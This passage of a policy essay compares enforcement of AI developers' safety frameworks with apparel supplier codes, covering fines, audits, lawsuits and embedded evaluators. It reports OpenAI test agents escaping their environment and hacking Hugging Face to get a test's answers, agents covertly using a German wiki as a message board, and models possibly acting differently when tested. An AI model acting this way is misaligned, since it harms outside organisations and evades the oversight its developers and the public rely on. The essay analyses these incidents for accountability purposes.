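Anthropic's 2026 revision moved it towards the position of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already reserved similar freedom. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presents some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and the company warns that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do.

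In practice, both companies have used the latitude in their policies' existing wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against behaviour the developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear, but no independent body existed to decide the question before release.

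Google promises in its policy to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first answered the Midas Project's questions by pointing to its evaluations of the older model, and later said it had run more. A supplier has less room to argue this way with a brand's auditor, because the brand decides what its own code means.

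### The Sullivan Principles

The Sullivan Principles offer a rough test of whether supplier codes would have worked if the companies that wrote them had also owned the factories. American companies operating in apartheid South Africa signed this code between 1977 and 1994, and it covered their own subsidiaries and affiliates there. Because they owned all or part of these workplaces, they could not blame an independent supplier. Seidman (2003) used the case in *Monitoring Multinationals* to examine what such codes can achieve.

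Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and a director of General Motors, drew up the code with executives from large American companies. It called for desegregated workplaces, equal pay for equal work and training for black employees. The first version did not include union recognition, apparently because several important companies refused to accept it.

Campaigners thought Sullivan's code was too weak and wanted the companies to leave South Africa, but their pressure made it matter. After student protests, Harvard and other universities decided to keep shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and used the code to judge them. Pension funds, cities and state legislatures followed. By 1985, 112 of the 250 American companies in South Africa had signed.

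The signatories had planned to publish only a joint report on their progress. Investors needed to tell one company from another, so the consulting firm Arthur D. Little began publishing a grade for each. The signatories paid the firm about $18,000 a month. Seidman notes that studies at the time found the grades had no serious effect on share prices, yet many companies tied their South African managers' bonuses to the grades.

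Most of the data behind the ratings came from the companies themselves, and Arthur D. Little fully verified only one item, spending on community projects. Within five years managers had learned that the surest way to a good rating was to donate to schools, clinics and similar projects. By June 1985 companies had spent more than $15 million on such projects and on training, and nobody assessed whether the money did any good. As far as Seidman could establish, the monitors never checked the later principle on freedom of association at all. In her account, black trade unionists in the mid-1980s most often responded to questions about the Sullivan Principles by asking what they were.

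There was some progress in the workplaces, where the share of supervisory staff whom the companies classed as black, coloured or Asian rose from 3 percent in 1977 to 16 percent in 1993. But there is no evidence that the signatories narrowed the gap between average black and white wages. Recession limited hiring and training, and apartheid law would have held back even a willing employer, so the code can't be blamed for all of the poor results. But common ownership plainly did not stop local managers from satisfying the monitor instead of helping the workers, much as managers in garment factories did.

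The Sullivan Principles had one advantage over AI safety policies, in that no company could rewrite them by itself when they became inconvenient. Pressure from campaigners made the code stricter, and by 1985 signatories had to oppose apartheid publicly. Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its central promise and gave a lack of political pressure for safety as one of its reasons. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

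Some of Anthropic's new public goals also resemble the Sullivan grades, but have no outside grader. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for discovering such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The comparison with outsiders gives the result some substance, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged whether it had succeeded.

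Other things being equal, an expensive AI safety rule is less likely to hold than a supplier code because the developer that wrote the rule can remove it and be in full compliance the next morning. A factory that breaks a supplier code is still in breach, and a brand or campaigner can keep saying so for years. The Sullivan case suggests that steady outside pressure can partly make up for this difference, though that pressure was helped by an unusually clear moral cause and by investors who were prepared to sell.

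### Codes for the companies that label data

The apparel comparison applies directly to one part of the AI industry, the preparation of training data. Developers often hire contractors in poorer countries to employ the people who sort, label and rate this data. Google, Microsoft and others publish supplier codes of conduct with rules on pay, hours and safety. As in apparel, the client writes the standard and negotiates the price, and a separate company pays the workers.

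Time magazine reported in January 2023 on one such arrangement in Kenya. OpenAI had hired a contractor called Sama to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI needed to train a filter for them. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama said the rate also had to cover its buildings, benefits and other costs. OpenAI told Time that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had understood counselling to be available. When Sama ended the work eight months early, most of the labellers moved to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs.

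The report doesn't show whether a supplier code would have changed any of this. But the arrangement had the features that weakened codes in the garment trade: a distant client, an employer constrained by what the client paid, and workers who suffered when the contract ended. A client whose labellers work on its own software might at least have better records of their hours than a brand gets from a factory. But there is little reason to expect data labelling codes to work better than garment codes unless clients also pay suppliers enough to meet the standards they set.

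## Who can penalise a company that breaks its own policy?

An AI developer that breaks its own safety policy can now be fined under California law, whereas supplier codes mostly had no legal force. But the maximum fine for one violation is less than a large developer earns in a day. Such fines may make companies keep promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a risk rating, but they probably won't make anyone delay a valuable model. Customers and investors could do a developer far more damage, though there is little sign so far that they have over a broken safety policy.

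### What customers and investors can do

A brand could penalise a factory by moving its orders, without proving anything in court. Penalising the brand was much harder, because shoppers can't tell from a shirt which factory made it, and a boycott works only if thousands of people join.

Universities had power over clothing companies because they license their names and logos to them. In 2009 Russell Athletic, an American sportswear company, closed a factory in Honduras soon after the workers there formed a union. Russell owned the factory, so, like an AI developer, it had no supplier to blame. Students persuaded nearly 100 universities to end or suspend their licences with Russell, and that November the company agreed to open a new unionised plant and rehire 1,200 workers.

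Businesses and governments are the customers most likely to have this kind of power over an AI developer, since each spends far more than a shopper does. Some also have a selfish reason to care whether the developer follows its safety policy. Underpaying a garment worker doesn't make the shirt worse for its buyer, but a model that breaks into strangers' computers might break into its customer's too. This reason is weaker for other dangers. A bank loses little if its AI supplier skips a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because most victims of an attack would be other people.

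A large customer could also write the developer's safety policy into its contract, so that breaking the policy would be a breach of contract. Brands and unions did something similar in the Bangladesh Accord, their 2013 agreement on factory safety, which provided for binding arbitration.

A government can also use its buying power against a company that keeps its commitments. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Those limits concerned how customers could use the models and were not part of Anthropic's safety policy. Still, other developers could see that a company can lose business by keeping a promise as well as by breaking one.

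Investors seem tolerant so far. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly two months after its AI agents had hacked another company. The valuation might have been higher without the hack, but investors didn't seem about to withdraw.

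A public listing would give investors another way to punish a developer, because shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus. The threat of a lawsuit would deter a company from lying about its safety policy, but it would do less to deter one from weakening the policy openly or after warning investors that it might.

### Two agreements at the White House

American presidents have twice responded to a scandal in the apparel or AI industry by inviting the companies to the White House. In 1996 campaigners revealed that teenagers in Honduras had sewn clothes sold under the name of the television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford. That August President Clinton convened the Apparel Industry Partnership, a group of brands, unions and campaigning organisations, to agree on common standards.

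On 29 September 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees them all.

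| | Apparel Industry Partnership | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Brands, unions, human rights and consumer groups | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| Subject | Pay, hours, safety and union rights in suppliers' factories | The companies' own controls on their most advanced models |
| Outside check | Independent monitors for factories | An independent auditor or evaluator for each company's controls |
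| Fine for a breach | None | None |

The apparel group published a code in April 1997, but its members argued for more than a year about wages and who would do the monitoring. In November 1998 a smaller group agreed to set up the Fair Labor Association to run the inspections. UNITE, the main American garment workers' union, refused to join because the agreement did not require a living wage and, in its view, the monitoring was too weak. Under the original plan, companies would choose their own monitors from an approved list and pay them. The association began choosing the monitors itself in 2002, six years after the apparel group first met.

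For AI companies, the question of who can penalise them is still mostly unsettled. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements for now, but it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

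The Apparel Industry Partnership had an advantage here because its unions could judge the result and leave. When UNITE refused to sign, anyone following the talks learned that the main garment union thought the deal was weak. Only companies and the president signed the White House Accord, so it has no independent member who could leave.

### Nike v. Kasky

Courts played little part in enforcing supplier codes. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, factory workers in China, Bangladesh and several other countries argued that Walmart's code obliged the company to monitor their employers. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2009, reasoning that Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had never promised to do so.

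*Nike v. Kasky* concerned what Nike told the public about its factories. The company had answered its critics in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, claiming among other things that its suppliers obeyed local wage laws and protected workers from abuse. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike under California's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law, alleging that some of these claims were untrue. At that time a person could bring such a case without having lost anything.

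Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, so the First Amendment protected its statements even if some of them were wrong. Two lower courts agreed. In May 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky, four to three. It classed the statements as commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers. A state may punish commercial speech that is false or misleading.

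The US Supreme Court heard Nike's appeal but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the case. That September Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, so no court ever decided whether Nike's statements were false.

In California, the ruling made it risky for a company to lie about its factories, but also to discuss them at all. Nike cited the case when it decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. In 2004 the state's voters restricted lawsuits like Kasky's to people who had lost money or property, which excluded most activists. The state's attorney general could still sue.

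### How California turned a policy into a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes AI safety policies legally binding, as the workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* wanted a court to do with Walmart's code. It applies to developers of the largest models if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and carry it out, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

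A company that breaks its own framework can therefore break the law even if no other rule forbids what it did. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, it can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to failing to publish the required documents, failing to report a serious incident, and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework. For statements on these subjects, the legislature has answered the question that *Nike v. Kasky* left open. Only the attorney general can sue, so someone in Kasky's position today could complain to that office but couldn't bring the case.

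A weakness in the law's design is that a company must cover certain topics in its framework but decides how strict to be. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," says Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project. The company can also change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. In terms of the earlier model, the law adds a fine F for breaking a rule but only slightly raises R, the cost of revising one.

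A developer can also keep its stricter promises in a separate document from the one it writes to comply with the law, as Anthropic does. OpenAI also has two documents. It describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, for California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice on AI. If a court treated only the *Frontier Governance Framework* as legally binding, OpenAI could break a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework without owing a fine under Senate Bill 53.

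### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking even the promises in the second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework commits OpenAI to rating each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each rating is a tier from one to three, and OpenAI lists safeguards for each tier.

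Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then published three sets of safety documents without any tiers, covering a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts these as at least three violations of the law.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how those practices meet legal requirements. This reply is partly persuasive, because OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the older framework's highest level, so it hadn't ignored that danger. But the Midas Project objects that the older framework has no category for loss of control, which OpenAI had specifically promised to rate.

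Unlike most alleged breaches of AI safety policies, this one is easy to check. Readers can look for the tiers in the published documents, and Fortune found none. Filling in twelve ratings would have cost OpenAI very little compared with building a model, so it is hard to explain the omission as an attempt to save money. OpenAI may simply have read its own document differently. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

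Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced a penalty over the missing tiers. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office was already investigating OpenAI over a different matter and was continuing to monitor AI companies' compliance with state law when it served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

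### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

That investigation led to a much larger case. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

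California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The title page cites California's public nuisance statute and the Unfair Competition Law, which Kasky had used against Nike. It doesn't cite Senate Bill 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unfair practice.

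According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the fine in this case as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. These fines can add up to a large total because a court can count many violations when a company repeats a misleading claim. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

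Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI hand over any profits from the alleged violations and to order it to stop the practices. An order to stop could matter more than the fine to a developer racing its rivals. A brand could also stop a factory's work by cutting its purchases, but the brand was the factory's customer and wanted cheap shirts. An attorney general has political interests, but he doesn't depend on OpenAI for a product.

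State officials have other ways to press the company. In October 2025 Bonta's office said it had secured safety concessions during its review of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT under consumer protection and other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida's suit shows that a state can sue an AI developer without waiting for a law about AI. Lawsuits are slow, though, and a model may be out of date before a judge rules on how its developer tested it.

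### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but with higher fines for repeat offenders. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations*, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the attorney general brings the case. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

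Illinois has gone further on inspection. Its Senate Bill 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require such audits. "Independent" needs a careful definition, because auditors in the garment trade recorded fewer violations when the factory paid them.

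More laws may follow. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a stricter bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

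The European Union's AI Act depends less on what a company chooses to promise. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can follow the EU's code of practice to show compliance, and signatories of its safety chapter must write a framework and carry it out. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that wrote an empty framework could therefore still break the EU law, but it is much less clear that it would break California's.

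EU law on clothing supply chains has moved in the same direction, but much later in the industry's history. Under a directive adopted in 2024, large companies must have a code of conduct, obtain contractual assurances from their business partners and check that those partners comply. National authorities supervise the companies and can examine the codes. Vandenbroucke points out in *The Evolution of Codes of Conduct to Ensure Labor Rights* that the directive lets companies largely decide what to put in a code, while suppliers often bear the cost of following it. She also reports scholars' concern that authorities might accept outside audits as adequate proof, despite the poor record of such audits.

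EU lawmakers then weakened the directive before any company had to comply with it. In December 2025 they agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in revenue, to drop its common rule on civil liability and to delay compliance until July 2029. By then supplier codes will have existed for more than 35 years. In California, AI companies became liable to legal penalties for breaking their safety policies a little over two years after Anthropic published the first such policy. Legislators may weaken the AI laws too, but AI companies have had much less time to get used to policies they could break without punishment.

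### Why the fine may be too small

Suppose a developer has $500 million in yearly revenue, about the smallest amount that brings it under the California law. Its framework promises a safety test that would delay its next model by a month. If it skips the test, it faces a $1 million fine. Suppose also that the attorney general has a one-in-four chance of finding out, though nobody knows the true figure.

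The expected fine is

1/4 × $1,000,000 = $250,000.

The company earns about $42 million a month, so $250,000 is a little over four hours' revenue. A month's delay would cost it less than $42 million, because it would still sell its older models and would make some of the new model's sales later. But losing even a tenth of a month's revenue would cost it nearly 17 times the expected fine.

Ashenfelter and Smith's model needs a small change here, because a developer that skips a test and releases its model on time keeps the month it gained even if it is caught. Complying is more profitable only if the expected fine exceeds the full cost of the delay. If that cost were $42 million and the chance of detection stayed at one in four, the fine would have to exceed about $167 million.

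| Maximum fine | Expected fine at a one-in-four chance | Equivalent revenue for this company |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | $250,000 | About 4 hours |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | $750,000 | About 13 hours |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act, 30 days: $30 million | $7.5 million | About 5 days |
| EU: 3 percent of yearly revenue | $3.75 million | Under 3 days |

For a company with 40 times the revenue, California's maximum fine would equal only a few minutes of revenue. The European fine would still equal nearly three days of revenue, because it rises with the company's revenue.

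The sums leave out several consequences that could hurt the company much more than the fine: legal fees, a court order halting its work, lost customers, resignations by staff who believed in the policy, and harsher laws afterwards. A court might also find many violations instead of one. The threat of these consequences may well be what keeps a developer to its policy today. But they are uncertain, and a company that believes it is a month ahead of its rivals may be willing to risk them.

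The factory in the earlier example stood to lose more if caught than it saved by underpaying its workers, so a moderate chance of detection was enough to deter it. The developer in this example would gain by skipping the test even if the attorney general were certain to find out, because the $1 million penalty is much less than the month is worth. More inspection without larger penalties would therefore help less in AI than it would have helped in apparel. If anything, the comparison with sweatshops makes AI policies look easier to enforce than they are, at least where a promise is expensive to keep.

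Raising the fine would help, but a higher fine alone would also give companies a reason to promise less. Nike published less about its factories once it faced liability for what it wrote, and a developer facing a $167 million fine for skipping a test could remove the test from its framework. Larger fines are more likely to work where the law also sets minimum requirements, as the EU's AI Act does.

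## Can outsiders see when an AI developer breaks its policy?

Outsiders can easily see some breaches of an AI safety policy but not others. Any reader can find out if a developer fails to publish a document it promised. If its model damages another organisation's computers, the victim may notice, though perhaps without learning whose model it was. But if the developer skips a test or leaves out a safeguard, hardly anyone outside the company can tell. Tests and safeguards are the main point of these policies, so poor visibility probably makes the policies less likely to be followed than supplier codes. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit could change this, and in several respects they are more independent than the auditors who inspected factories.

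### Missing documents

The Midas Project needed only public documents to accuse OpenAI of leaving out its promised risk tiers. Clothing brands have also made promises that outsiders can check. Nike has published a list of its supplier factories since 2005, and campaigners would soon notice if it stopped. But outsiders can't tell from the list whether workers in those factories were paid for overtime.

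Public documents about AI have much the same limit, as a study of earlier promises illustrates. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies' promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. These commitments were vaguer than today's AI safety policies but covered some of the same topics.

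Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

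OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that is higher than its own scores for the companies allow.)

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same score as a company that doesn't guard them, and there are good security reasons not to disclose. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, so a missing document is a breach in itself only for that commitment. Even OpenAI fell short on it, because the researchers gave it no credit for reporting its models' limitations or the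 uses they were suited to.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those with no models that generate either got full marks. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study is a good measure of disclosure but much weaker evidence of how companies behave.

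A policy can make a hidden breach visible by requiring a document at each step. If a developer has to publish the results of every evaluation before it releases a model, readers can see when one is missing. The study's recommendations go some way towards this. They say that commitments should specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies could report on each one after six months. But a complete set of documents can still be false, as happened in the garment trade, where factories kept complete sets of false time sheets.

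### Failures on other people's systems

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected a break-in earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model they were using.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On 20 July it concluded that the activity was probably connected to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

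To its credit, OpenAI disclosed its link to the attack within a day or so of discovering that link. But for five days people knew about the attack without knowing who was responsible, and they found out because OpenAI told them. Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped to notice the attack. It is an AI company with its own security staff, and it used AI tools to spot the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. A school or a small shop might have noticed nothing, or blamed an ordinary criminal.

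The other case took much longer to become public. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board in May. By June the site's moderator was deleting pages, so someone outside OpenAI had seen the activity within weeks. The wider public did not hear about it until September.

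In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, were searching the internet for AI agents acting without permission when they found more than 15,000 edits on the wiki. The two researchers published their findings on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had by then known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents, and that the wiki incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Four days later, Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reported that the company had admitted its incident reporting needed to improve.

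The researchers traced the agents to OpenAI partly by luck. About half the agents had chosen usernames that suggested a link to the company. Server logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. With fewer clues, Von Arx and Byrd might have found the edits without learning whose agents made them.

The apparel counterpart is a factory fire or building collapse. Neighbours and families know about it immediately, but they may not know which brands bought from the factory. After Rana Plaza collapsed, campaigners searched the rubble for clothing labels because some brands had not said whether they used factories there. In both industries, the victims could see the damage but had to work out, or be told, which large company was involved.

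Outsiders also had to work out whether anyone had broken a rule. Hugging Face could see that agents had entered its systems, but not whether OpenAI had followed its own safety procedures beforehand. California alleges that OpenAI didn't follow them, and a court will probably need the company's internal records to decide. A visible failure gives outsiders a valuable reason to ask for those records, but only after the harm has happened.

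### Tests that nobody ran

A factory can record a fire drill it never held, or write down eight hours for a twelve-hour shift. These are the closest apparel counterparts to skipping an evaluation at an AI developer. They are hard to hide completely because factories are in towns, where neighbors can see the lights on at midnight, unions hear complaints, and reporters can wait at the gate to talk to workers going home.

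The Cornell analysis found that much still stayed hidden, even from auditors who went inside the factories. Finding problems sometimes made little difference, because brands that knew about excessive overtime often kept setting the deadlines that caused it. Secrecy was therefore not the main reason supplier codes failed, and openness alone may not be enough to make AI policies work.

An AI developer can hide a breach more easily than a factory can. Workers notice when a factory keeps them until midnight or cuts their pay, but a skipped evaluation may leave no trace except a missing entry in a computer log. Outsiders know that Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024 because Anthropic disclosed it. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but outsiders can't tell how many similar lapses other developers have not disclosed.

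Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can learn more from it than shoppers can from a shirt. Anyone with an account can ask the model for something dangerous and see whether it refuses. But companies don't always encourage such checks. Half of the companies that Wang and colleagues studied scored zero on the White House commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The study also cites earlier research suggesting that companies' policies discourage outside testing, since researchers may fear legal action.

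Testing released models doesn't cover the ones a company keeps to itself. Most of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues from this case that outside tests just before release come too late. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right, because a pre-release test would never have covered that prototype. Models may also behave differently during tests, as factories did when inspectors came.

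### How much an auditor could detect

Outside auditors could look for skipped tests if companies gave them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be after a given amount of time and access. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research. But the paper acknowledges that the cheaper audits could establish little.

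| Level | Time and access | Would it reveal a skipped test? | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some internal documents | Only if the company's documents gave it away | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months; internal records, interviews across departments | Yes, in the areas examined, unless the company concealed it | $1 million or more |
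| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | Probably, even if the company tried to conceal it | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Almost certainly, even against sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They may discover that a model can write working attack code, but they can't tell whether the company's staff followed its documented procedures. At the second level, they rerun some of the company's evaluations and compare its records with what staff say in interviews. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting of good results, but Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors at this level still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant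 for a company that might be actively deceiving its auditors.

In January 2026 only the first level was in use. The paper estimated that the second could be ready by the middle of that year, and the third and fourth might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. It recommended the first level as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Even the first level would cost at least 80 times as much as the most expensive social audit in the research that Human Rights Watch cited, but a large AI developer is far more complicated than a sewing factory and can afford to pay more.

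A simple example shows what the second level might achieve. Suppose a developer's policy requires 40 evaluations and the developer skips two of them. An auditor picks ten of the 40 at random and asks for the original logs. The chance of picking at least one of the skipped evaluations is

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 44%.

If the auditor checks 30 evaluations instead of ten, the chance rises to about 94 percent. But if the developer chooses which ten the auditor sees, the chance could be zero. Who decides what the auditor looks at therefore matters a great deal, perhaps more than how long the auditor stays.

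It also matters which models an auditor examines. A developer may have dozens of versions in use at once, including research models and versions built for particular customers. An auditor could correctly conclude that the main public model was well protected but miss a more dangerous one used inside the company. Garment auditors had the same problem when a supplier passed inspection at its main plant but sent extra orders to an uninspected workshop. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company for this reason. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good explanation.

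### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access to an AI company's systems and staff as an employee. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

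METR's first results appeared three weeks later. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August, before the announcement, until 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, which is directly relevant to the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

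METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of this figure, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Since the threshold refers to a doubling, even people who had spent eleven weeks inside the company couldn't say with confidence whether Anthropic had reached it. A factory inspector who found a locked fire exit, by contrast, could be confident that it was a violation. Outsiders have trouble judging whether AI companies follow their policies partly because of secrecy, but also because even experts with full access would interpret the evidence differently.

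Readers of the report had even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and a safety campaigner might share it. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

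So readers know that something is missing but can't judge it for themselves, and in effect they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is still a considerable improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. Its review of the early-warning threshold also showed that it doesn't simply repeat the company's view. When garment auditors disagreed with a factory, the public usually didn't hear about it.

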